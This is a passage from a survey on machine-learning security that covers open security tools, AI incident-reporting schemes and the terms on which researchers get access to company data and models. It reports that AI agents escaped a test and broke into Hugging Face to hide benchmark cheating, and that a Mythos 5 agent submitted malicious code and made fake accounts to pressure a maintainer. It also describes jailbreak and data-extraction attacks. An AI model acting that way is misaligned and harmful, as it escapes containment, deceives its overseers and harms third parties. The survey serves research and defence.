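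Another possible remedy for the refusals is an OpenAI programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models for security work. OpenAI added Hugging Face to it. The programme would help a company only if it had joined before an emergency, and the company's logs would still go to an outside supplier. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it, which solves both problems for companies that can afford the hardware.

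### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA cited the intrusion when it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open security tools. The Linux Foundation named 37 founding members, while SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) puts the number at roughly two dozen. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cisco, Visa and Hugging Face.

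Members offered a wide range of software, including these projects:

| Member | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | NOOA | Makes an agent's behaviour easier to test and trace |
| Microsoft | PyRIT | Attacks AI systems to find weaknesses |
| HPE | SPIFFE/SPIRE | Verifies the identity of agents and services |
| Amazon | Cedar | Expresses rules about who may do what |
| IBM and Red Hat | Lightwell | Supplies signed patches for open-source software |
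| Uber | ADR | Monitors employees' agents |

Several of the tools contributed to the Open Secure AI Alliance, including PyRIT, Cedar and SPIFFE/SPIRE, were public before the alliance existed. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also mentions Safetensors, which Hugging Face had offered to the PyTorch Foundation, a different body. The list of contributions is therefore little indication of how much new work the alliance has produced. Bringing the projects together may still be useful, since an engineer could combine one member's identity checks with another's access rules.

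The partners NVIDIA names are mostly companies, with some foundations and research groups but no universities. The alliance invites researchers to join, but so far it is mainly a way for companies to share tools with one another, and the tools do not come with the production data that academics lack.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not part of NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance at its launch. Muncaster (2026) found no clear reason for their absence in *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, and quoted a security executive who thought the alliance would need the leading developers to succeed. Google and OpenAI do not seem to have objected to openness in general. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both signed a separate industry letter supporting open-weight models, while Anthropic did not. OpenAI and Anthropic were still outside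 the alliance in September.

Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, called it "a little troubling" that one company, NVIDIA, largely directed the alliance. NVIDIA sells the chips that businesses need to run open models themselves, so it stands to gain if they do. The alliance moved to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, and the Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced the move on 14 September.

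The move should make it easier for NVIDIA's competitors to contribute, but members still decide which of their tools to release, and they are unlikely to choose one that makes their products look bad. Open code offers some protection against this, because outsiders can check what a tool tests and add what its sponsor left out, as the US institute did with AgentDojo.

The Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, lists one proposal open for comment, a plan called SAFE for sharing reports of AI incidents. The page describes the alliance's aims but gives no figures for how many companies use its tools or what they have found with them.

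### Whether openness helps attackers more

Criminals can also use open-source tools, which are free and reduce the work an attack takes. An attack that once took a specialist two weeks to reproduce may take an afternoon with such a tool.

The danger differs between tools. RAMPART is of little use to an outsider, who usually cannot write an adapter for a company's agent or see which tools it called. garak works on any chatbot, so an attacker can use it against a public one. Its developers can argue that most of its attacks were already public and that the chatbot's owner could have run the same tests first, but this is convincing only if owners run them. The unprotected LiteLLM gateways that Wiz found suggest that many owners neglect even well-known problems.

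Capable open-weight models can help people find unpublished flaws, which makes their release harder to judge. In a public letter in July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they widen access and give customers more control. However, he doubted that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers". A developer cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights, and can do little to monitor its use or keep its safeguards in place. Amodei's main example was biology, where he feared that someone might create a dangerous virus quickly while a defence against it took years.

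This concern was also why Anthropic stayed out of the alliance, according to The Stack's *Anthropic insists it's not pushing open weight AI ban, but*. The concern is a reason to be cautious about open models, but it applies much less to a file format or a set of tests, which are a large part of what members contributed.

The alliance's supporters accept that people can misuse open models and remove their safeguards. They reply that closed models can be misused too, and that defenders need tools as capable as the attackers' own. The Hugging Face intrusion gives some support to both claims, because the models that broke in were closed ones that had escaped from a test, and the defenders relied on an open one. But the biology example does not apply well to software, where a company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. Neither side has measured how much attackers and defenders each gain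 from an open release.

Amodei wants developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for dangerous abilities before release. NVIDIA also calls for "rigorous evaluation". Such tests could show whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, but not how quickly thousands of companies would use it to repair their own software, which also depends on the budgets, staff and priorities that practitioners described in interviews.

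## Sharing records of AI security incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the database's editors decide what to include. In 2022 it held over 1,600 reports. Searches for two terms that researchers use for attacks on ML returned two and six reports, respectively.

By March 2026, the database had grown to 5,499 reports covering 1,366 incidents, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. There are more reports than incidents because several outlets may write about the same event. Most of the reports contain only basic details, and few have the labels a researcher would need to sort them by cause or type of harm.

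The small numbers from 2022 do not show that attacks on ML were rare. A journalist writing about the man who wore wigs to fool an identity check would have had little reason to use a phrase like "adversarial example". An incident also reaches the database only if somebody notices and discloses it, and companies can often keep attacks on their own systems secret.

Public databases are more useful for broad comparisons than for finding out why an incident happened, which takes more detail. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) compares 1,130 incidents from the AI Incident Database with the kinds of flaw that AI vendors' disclosure policies cover. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases lack logs of what the system did, details of how it worked and information about its tools.

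### What a useful record contains

Suppose a news article reports that an email assistant forwarded a company's contracts to a stranger. The developer of a similar assistant would learn that this can happen, but not how to prevent it.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on comments from 23 experts to suggest what a record of an attack on an AI agent should contain. The experts came from universities and companies such as Microsoft and IBM, and included Battista Biggio, who had defended academic attacks in the Twitter exchange. An attack on an older ML model may involve one input and one output, but an attack on an agent can take many steps. The table applies some of the suggestions to the email assistant.

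| What the record holds | What a researcher could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Messages the agent received, including the attacker's | How to repeat the attack |
| Versions of the model, tools and other components | Whether other products are exposed |
| Each step the agent took and each tool it used | Where a defence could have stopped the attack |
| What the agent read from and wrote to its memory | Whether the attacker had planted something earlier |
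| The agent's permissions and independence | How much damage was possible |

A researcher would also want to know which defences the attack met and how many similar sessions ended without trouble.

Companies have to start collecting this information before anything goes wrong, as the gaps in Microsoft's RAGFlow records showed. They also need to keep it long enough. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

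Detailed records carry the same privacy risks as other production data. They may also contain working access keys, so a collection of records would attract attackers. The experts raised concerns about leaks and about attacks on the reporting system. A private exchange can reduce the risk of leaks by limiting who reads the records.

### MITRE and the Frontier Model Forum

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, with case studies. In October 2024 it added a scheme for sharing incidents, after working with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident through a website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group, which receives anonymised data about incidents involving AI systems in real use.

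This gives companies a reason to contribute, but an academic with no incident to submit has no obvious way to join. Anonymising the data can also remove details that researchers need, such as an unusual combination of model and tools that might identify the product.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, runs a much narrower exchange. In March 2025 its members agreed to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes:

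- flaws in advanced models, such as new jailbreaks;
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared this information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that the sharing had supported their efforts to make models safer. The update does not say how much they shared or give an example of a defence that a company changed as a result. Secrecy may be reasonable when the subject is biological weapons, but it means outsiders have only the members' word that the exchange helps. The Forum planned to extend the exchange beyond its members, starting with other developers of advanced AI.

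### Plans for a US government centre

The US government announced a broader scheme, an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), in its AI Action Plan of 2025. Many industries, such as water and finance, have an ISAC, which passes warnings about attacks between companies and the government. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead of an industry. It would probably let AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then warn businesses.

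In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said that a draft memo was still moving through government and that he knew of no launch date for the planned AI information-sharing center. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that officials wanted to avoid duplicating schemes companies already had.

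The government's later announcements concerned other groups. In July it set up a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share software flaws found by AI systems (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*). In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force, and experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought this could make it harder to work with infrastructure operators.

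On 12 November the task force's subcommittee on incident reporting discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, but it announced no new rule. Records of such attacks would be only partly relevant to ML security. Knowing how criminals used AI to break into a bank's ordinary software, for example, would not help researchers much in understanding how someone might fool the bank's fraud detector.

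### The SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says that companies usually investigate AI incidents internally, so others do not learn from them. SAFE would collect confidential reports, look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them.

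Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the events that members would have to report. They include cases in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without permission;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to keep the agent's prompts, its permissions, and the record of its steps and tool use. These records cover much of what Pustozerova and colleagues recommend. Under the draft, a company must report an incident even if its AI system treated the target as simulated, which would otherwise be a likely excuse for not reporting.

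| Draft deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Warn affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour deadline in an article on the draft, and also noted that security, legal and investigative needs could limit what a company publishes after 30 days.

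SAFE might also publish reusable tests and detection rules. Engineers could add those tests to a tool such as garak or RAMPART, so that many other companies could routinely check for the problem behind one company's incident.

The draft invites independent researchers to take part, alongside AI developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators. Access to the confidential reports would matter most for research, since researchers could read anything SAFE published without taking part. Independent researchers are also more likely to have found a flaw than to have suffered an incident. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one of several affected companies. It proposes a standard report form and a centre to pass each report to every affected company. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's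 *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents FLARE-AI, a working demonstration of such a reporting system.

SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance listed it as open for comment. Its duties would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had recently broken into other organisations' systems, only if they chose to join.

| Scheme | Who reports | Who reads the records | What becomes public |
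|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from news articles | Anyone | All accepted reports |
| MITRE's incident sharing | Anyone | A trusted group, after anonymisation | Case studies and attack methods in ATLAS |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | General updates |
| AI-ISAC (planned) | Probably AI companies | Probably AI companies and government | Undecided |
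| SAFE (draft) | Participating organisations | SAFE's analysts, with warnings to affected organisations | Some preliminary reports, and recommendations |

### The comparison with aviation

SAFE's designers modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots and other aviation workers use to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. Wei and Heim (2025) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that the NASA system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA removes the reporters' names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

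In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported an accidental flight into restricted airspace, argues that NASA's aviation incident reporting system works because NASA is a public body that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them. Participants would run SAFE and governments would only observe, so it has no equivalent body. Accascina accepts that individual reports should stay confidential but wants the lessons to be public by default. He would let the company involved correct errors and point out dangers, but not decide alone what to publish.

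NASA's involvement does not guarantee success either. NASA also runs a similar scheme for US railways, but only 23 of 800 companies joined it. Wei and Heim warn that AI developers may be equally reluctant, since they compete closely and already withhold information about their models and training data.

### The demand for public reports

In October 2026, 420 scientists, including Biggio, Apruzzese and Arp, signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). They wanted an international body to record containment failures, in which an AI model gets out of the environment meant to isolate it. Organisations would have to report every security incident involving such a failure, and the reports would eventually become public. The signatories also wanted developers to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default.

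The letter gives both learning and accountability as reasons for publication. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries serve both purposes, because people who fear punishment are less willing to volunteer information. They propose separate systems, for example a mandatory one for serious harm and a confidential one for near misses. The letter's demand and SAFE could therefore coexist. Neither would necessarily cover an ordinary evasion attack, such as a phishing page that gets past a detector, because no AI system breaks out or exceeds its permissions in such an attack.

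### What one published report revealed

A report on tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, illustrates what publishing incident records can offer. UK AISI examined 122 runs of AI agents, including 43 of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In ten of the runs, it found 19 cases of an agent going beyond what the test allowed. Seventeen cases came from Mythos 5 and the other two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

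Because the institute gave the total number of runs, outsiders can calculate a rate of about 8% (ten of 122 runs). If each run used only one model, Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Outsiders can't calculate such a rate from the AI Incident Database. The number of reports in it more than tripled between 2022 and 2026, but if AI use grew tenfold in that time, reports per use fell by about two thirds.

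Two details in the report are reasons to treat the 21% with caution. Most of the 19 cases were part of one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent between 25 and 28 July, rather than separate incidents. That agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had also turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so the rate is weak evidence about the version that customers use.

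The institute later replayed the scenario and reported in October that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. A news article would not have contained enough detail to run this experiment.

A company's first account of an incident may also need correction. OpenAI originally said that its models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, a later OpenAI report and an independent review by METR and Redwood Research traced the incident to May, seven weeks before the break-in. They concluded that the agents had already cheated and were trying to work out how to hide it. A database that kept only the first version would have recorded the wrong motive and perhaps led researchers to study the wrong defence.

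### Conflicting definitions

Researchers cannot simply combine records from different schemes, because the schemes count different events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions.

| Definition | What counts | Are near misses included? | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Yes | None |
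| OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment | No | None |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | Death, other serious harm, serious disruption of infrastructure or breaches of fundamental rights | No | 2 to 15 days |
| California, "critical safety incident" | Certain events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some deception by a model that raises catastrophic risk | Only in the case of deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life |

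New York's law adopts California's definition of an incident. It includes the theft of an advanced model's weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, even though this would be one of the most serious attacks an AI company could suffer. The Hugging Face intrusion clearly meets SAFE's draft definition. Nobody appears to have been hurt, so in California it would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk.

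Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count a repeated failure. If one malicious email hijacks the same assistant at a thousand companies, one database might record a single incident and another a thousand. Both counts could be correct under each database's rules, but adding them would give a meaningless total.

Incident records that leave out near misses lose a lot of information. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If an email assistant obeyed an injected instruction, but the attack failed because the attacker had mistyped an address, the incident would reveal the same weakness as a successful theft. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses involving AI.

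### Liability and selective reporting

Companies may worry that a report will become evidence in a lawsuit, and SAFE offers no formal protection against this. An NVIDIA security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but the executive was talking about a draft. Companies may be less willing to share after a real incident that has angered customers.

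The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects US companies from liability when they share certain information about threats and defences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the law is due to expire on 11 December 2026. Even while the law is in force, it may not protect a company that shares a full account of its own mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) raises the related problem that companies may stop warning each other informally if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report.

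Mandatory reporting reduces a company's freedom to stay silent only if the rules are clear. Some US states required companies to report stolen data unless it was encrypted. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that companies used this exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. AI companies could similarly dispute whether harm was "serious" or whether an agent had exceeded its permissions.

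Companies also cannot report incidents they miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A shared collection will therefore mainly contain incidents that companies noticed easily and were not too embarrassed to report.

### Whether sharing improves defences

The evidence that companies share information is much stronger than the evidence that sharing makes AI systems safer. The Frontier Model Forum's update shows only that companies share information. The growth of the AI Incident Database shows that people submit reports, but not that developers read them or change their products.

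The number of reports can't show whether a sharing scheme reduces incidents, because a successful scheme may also lead members to report more of them. Suppose members suffer 1,000 incidents a year and report 10% of them, which gives 100 reports. If a new scheme halves the incidents but raises the reporting rate to 40%, the number of reports doubles to 200.

Research on data breaches comes closest to measuring an effect. Kesari found that when US states required companies to report breaches to the state attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average. States that closed the encryption loophole received 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. These results support mandatory reporting to an authority more than voluntary exchanges such as SAFE. The companies may have improved their security to avoid reporting, without learning from one another's reports.

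A public disclosure may also prompt other companies to check their own records. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI described its models' escape. SiliconANGLE reports that on 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The timing suggests but does not prove that the two disclosures are connected. Anthropic could publish only because it had kept records to search.

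If SAFE went ahead, it could collect better evidence whenever it turned an incident into a reusable test. Members could run the test before and after adopting the recommended defence and report how often the attack succeeded each time. To find out whether the defence also worked against new versions of the attack, they would have to hide some of them from the engineers who built the defence.

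## The terms on which companies give researchers access

When a company releases a dataset or reports an incident, it decides what outsiders will see. Researchers who need more information must ask the company for it or test its product from outside. The terms they work under affect who may publish the findings and whether anyone else can check them.

| Form of access | What the researcher sees | Who decides on publication | Who can check the result |
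|---|---|---|---|
| Joint authorship or placement | Internal records and staff | The company, or both sides together | People inside the company |
| On-site analysis | Raw records on the company's computers | The researcher, within a confidentiality agreement | Other researchers the company admits |
| Data under agreement | A copy of selected records | The researcher, within the licence | Other licence holders |
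| Structured model access | A model on special terms, for example before its release | Depends on the agreement | Testers with the same access |
| Bug bounty | The product, within a set scope | Often the company | The company, and sometimes outsiders |
| Uninvited testing | The product as any user sees it | The researcher | Anyone, until the product changes |

These are typical terms, and individual contracts differ.

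Joint work gives researchers the closest view of a company, as it did for the two Uber interns who worked on ADR. Shou, who worked at the security company Symantec, explains in *Ethical Considerations of Sharing Data for Cybersecurity Research* that companies like to use interns because the company keeps the intellectual property and the data is less likely to leak. But Shou adds that internships are often too short to produce significant results, and that research a company sponsors at a university benefits only a few people. Interns who hope for a job at the company also have a reason not to embarrass it.

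### Symantec's WINE platform

Around 2011 Symantec, the maker of Norton Antivirus, began letting academics analyse its data at its offices. *Toward a Standard Benchmark for Computer Security Research* (Dumitras and Shou, 2011) describes the platform, the Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE). It offered samples from five collections: unknown files that customers had downloaded, detections by Symantec's products on 130 million machines, spam, web addresses and malware.

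A project went through these steps:

1. The researcher submitted a proposal with a hypothesis and a list of the data needed.
2. A board of researchers from inside and outside Symantec judged it.
3. Symantec froze a copy of the data, so that others could later repeat the experiment on the same records.
4. The researcher paid a fee and worked at a Symantec laboratory in California or Virginia.
5. The researcher wrote a script that ran the whole experiment, and recorded the hypothesis, data and script in a shared lab book.

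The fee and the lab book appear in slides by Dumitraș and Neamtiu (2011), *Experimental Challenges in Cyber Security*. Shou and Dumitraș give the legal terms in *Worldwide Intelligence Network Environment (WINE)*. Researchers signed a confidentiality agreement that allowed publication, and they normally owned their results. In return, they gave Symantec a copy of everything they produced, for its internal use, and accepted all liability for using the data.

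Symantec did not reveal in detail how its sensors worked. Dumitras and Shou explain that a commercial product limits the reports it sends, and sometimes cuts them short, to avoid slowing customers' machines. A researcher who did not know when this had happened could mistake missing reports for a fall in attacks. The records did include the version of the reporting software and its known bugs, which would have helped with some of these problems.

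### What WINE made possible

The best-known study to use WINE measured zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has publicly disclosed. These attacks are hard to study because nobody knows what to look for while they are happening.

Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș began with the signatures that Symantec's products used to recognise attacks on known flaws, and found the malicious files those signatures had detected. They then searched older download records for the same files. Symantec had logged these files when they were still unknown, so the records could show that someone had received one before the flaw became public.

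Dumitraș's *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* reports 18 zero-day attacks in data from 11 million machines. For 11 of the 18 flaws, nobody had previously known of a zero-day attack. The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months. These durations are minimums, because there may have been earlier attacks that the data didn't capture.

This study is good evidence that production data can answer questions that other sources can't. Dumitraș points out that honeypots and laboratory experiments are unlikely to catch zero-day attacks because the attacks are so rare. The study is weaker evidence for the benefits of outside access, because both researchers worked at Symantec at the time.

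Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, objected to drawing conclusions about zero-day attacks from this kind of data. Criticising another paper that used WINE, Aitel (2016) asked what that paper would have looked like if the most popular zero-day flaw had been in Symantec's own product. An attacker who exploited that flaw might have avoided the software meant to record the attack. Aitel also complained that the paper confused files with flaws. The zero-day study would also miss any attack that left no file for Symantec to log.

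Other researchers used WINE to improve malware detection. *The Shape of Alerts* (2018) describes a method of combining alarms from detectors on many computers. On WINE records from five million machines, the method cut false alarms from about a million to 110,000, but it also missed 30,000 of the 137,000 malicious files. Precision rose from roughly 12% to 49%. The records covered 2008 to 2013, so they were at least four years old when the paper appeared.

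There seems to be no public account of when or why outside access to WINE ended. Symantec sold its business-security division to Broadcom in 2019, and the rest of the company became NortonLifeLock. According to NortonLifeLock's *Graduate Fellowship Program*, the laboratory that had hosted WINE stayed with NortonLifeLock and became the NortonLifeLock Research Group.

Shou had criticised earlier archives because the organisations that supplied their data could withdraw it, which made old experiments impossible to repeat. WINE was supposed to avoid this by keeping its data indefinitely, as far as cost and the law allowed. But Symantec also held the frozen copies and the lab book, so outsiders could use them only while the company and its successors allowed it.

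### CIDR and its contracts

If a company supplies a copy of its data under a contract, researchers don't have to travel to its offices. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes how this works for the Curated Industrial Developer Repository, a collection of about a billion lines of source code from 4,687 private software projects. The repository contains the kind of private code that Wan and colleagues said academics rarely see, though it is not a security dataset.

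Fermatix AI, which assembled the collection, signs one agreement with each contributor and another with each user. A contributor can first run a program on its own computers. The program sends Fermatix only a summary of a project, such as its size and programming languages. Fermatix can then decide whether it wants the code while the contributor's lawyers review the contract. A security company could similarly start by sending a university the number of alerts it holds, their dates and the types of label.

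Before handing over any code, the contributor must guarantee that:

- it owns the code, including the parts that employees and contractors wrote;
- the record of changes is authentic;
- it has disclosed any components that came from elsewhere;
- people, and not AI tools, wrote most of the code.

Researchers apply to Fermatix and sign a licence. They may not pass on the data or anything derived from it, or use it to identify the contributors. They must cite CIDR and report any sensitive information they come across.

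These rules cover risks that remain after anonymisation. Fermatix searches the current version of each project with its full set of detectors. A long-lived project has thousands of older file versions, so Fermatix checks their contents with simpler methods, which may miss a name or password. The final automated check can guarantee only that the detectors found nothing serious, though Savenkov calls it a "machine-verifiable guarantee". A distinctive coding style could also identify a contributor, and Fermatix has no automated defence against that.

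Contributors receive a royalty for each line of code when a user signs a licence. At a hypothetical rate of a hundredth of a cent per line, the 670 million eligible lines would cost Fermatix about $67,000 per licence. If Fermatix passed on costs of that size, a large AI company could afford them much more easily than a PhD student. Royalties may persuade more companies to contribute, but they could also exclude the researchers who most need the data.

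Results from CIDR are easier to check than results from WINE were, because another licence holder can repeat the experiment elsewhere. Anyone without a licence has to trust the researchers. The researchers would also need to ask whether a model trained on CIDR counts as derived from it, since they could not release the model if it did.

Fermatix sells the data, so its own test of the collection is not independent. The company trained a small language model on part of the collection and measured how well the model predicted code from projects it had not seen. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 2.479 to 2.369, a modest improvement of about 4%.

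### A government programme: GARD

Savenkov cites a study of 101 joint software engineering projects by companies and academics, which found measurable benefits but also difficulties with sharing data and with mismatched timetables. A government can ease the timetable problem by paying both sides to work on the same schedule.

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced an ML security programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). Participants included Intel, IBM, Google, MITRE, Georgia Tech and the University of Chicago. Some teams developed defences, and others developed ways to test them.

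GARD produced several public resources. Armory is a testbed that runs attacks and defences under the same conditions, so that researchers can compare them fairly. The programme also supported IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The APRICOT dataset contains more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to fool object detectors. Google contributed teaching material on how to test a defence properly.

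Anyone can use what GARD released without visiting a company or signing a contract, which makes it more durable than WINE. But GARD's tests relied mainly on public datasets, simulations and specially taken photographs. The companies contributed engineers and code, which are much easier to share than customers' records.

### Access to live models

An AI developer can let outsiders test a model without giving them any records of its use. With structured access, selected testers get more access to the model than ordinary customers do. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards turned off.

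In the United States, government testers' access to unreleased models depends on developers' cooperation. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that an executive order relied on developers to volunteer their models for government testing before release, and that companies were unsure what they would gain. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Government testers may learn things that no customer could, but academics outside the arrangement can't repeat their work.

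Bug bounties are open to many more people, but they cover only the systems and types of flaw that the company lists. A company may, for example, pay for a prompt injection that steals data but exclude a jailbreak that produces dangerous advice. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some AI companies reward reports of security flaws, but few strongly encourage research on safety. Many programmes also forbid participants to publish a flaw without permission.

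Researchers can also test a public product without an invitation. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and printed text it had memorised during training, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT later began refusing such requests.

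This outside test changed a product that millions of people used, although the researchers had no production data. The change was limited, since refusing one kind of request does not remove the memorised text from the model. The same approach also could not work on a system that outsiders cannot see, such as an office intrusion detector.

### The case for a safe harbour

Uninvited testing can break a product's terms of service. Goldman's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’* lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms often prohibited research on their models' vulnerabilities. Companies wrote these terms to deter malicious users, but the terms also apply to researchers who do the same things for a good reason.

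In 2024, Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. They examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The signatories also asked for fairer access, according to ARVA, a group that helped write the letter.

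In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that the existing rules lead researchers to avoid certain problems because they fear losing their accounts, and some also worry about their chances of a job at the company. Companies give some researchers explicit permission, but only through programmes whose participants they choose. A safe harbour would apply to anyone who followed its rules, including critics the company would not have selected.

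The proposal has a legal part, which protects researchers from lawsuits, and a technical part, which protects their accounts. The legal part is fairly simple, because a company can look at what someone did and decide not to sue. The technical part is harder, because the company's automated filters have to react before anyone knows who the user is, and an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for people in advance, though this would again favour researchers with good connections.

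Longpre later led the proposal for reporting flaws described in the previous section. According to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, some people post jailbreaks on social media, where criminals can read them, while others keep flaws secret because they fear a ban or prosecution. The proposal is linked to safe harbours because a reporting centre can't help with flaws that people are afraid to report.

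The contests support the idea of warning several companies, since attacks that beat one model often worked on others. But it is difficult to set a date for publication when many companies have to make repairs. If each of five companies independently has an 80% chance of fixing a flaw within 90 days, the chance that all five finish in time is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Waiting for the slowest company would leave customers of the others uninformed, while publishing on day 90 would probably expose somebody.

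### What companies and lawmakers had adopted by 2026

In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. About a year later, FAS judged that few had kept the promise.

HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It extends the safe harbour for ordinary security research that HackerOne launched in 2022, according to SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026). Companies that adopt the new terms agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. CyberScoop reports that they also agree to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work.

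HackerOne's safe harbour covers much of what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but adoption is voluntary. HackerOne's guidance defines a safe harbour as an organisation's promise about its own legal action, so it does not bind prosecutors or other companies. The guidance also says that each programme covers only the systems it explicitly includes, so a company could adopt the safe harbour and leave its newest model out of scope.

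State lawmakers mostly concentrated on developers. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for security research that uses AI. A Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for a cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The bill places no duty on researchers, but a developer trying to comply might block anyone whose requests resemble an attack. Hugging Face's staff ran into filters of this kind when they tried to analyse the logs of a break-in at their own company.

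Longpre and colleagues wanted protection for people who test AI models, while the Disclose.io analysis concerns people who use AI models to test other software. Many ML security researchers now do both, so they would need both kinds of protection.

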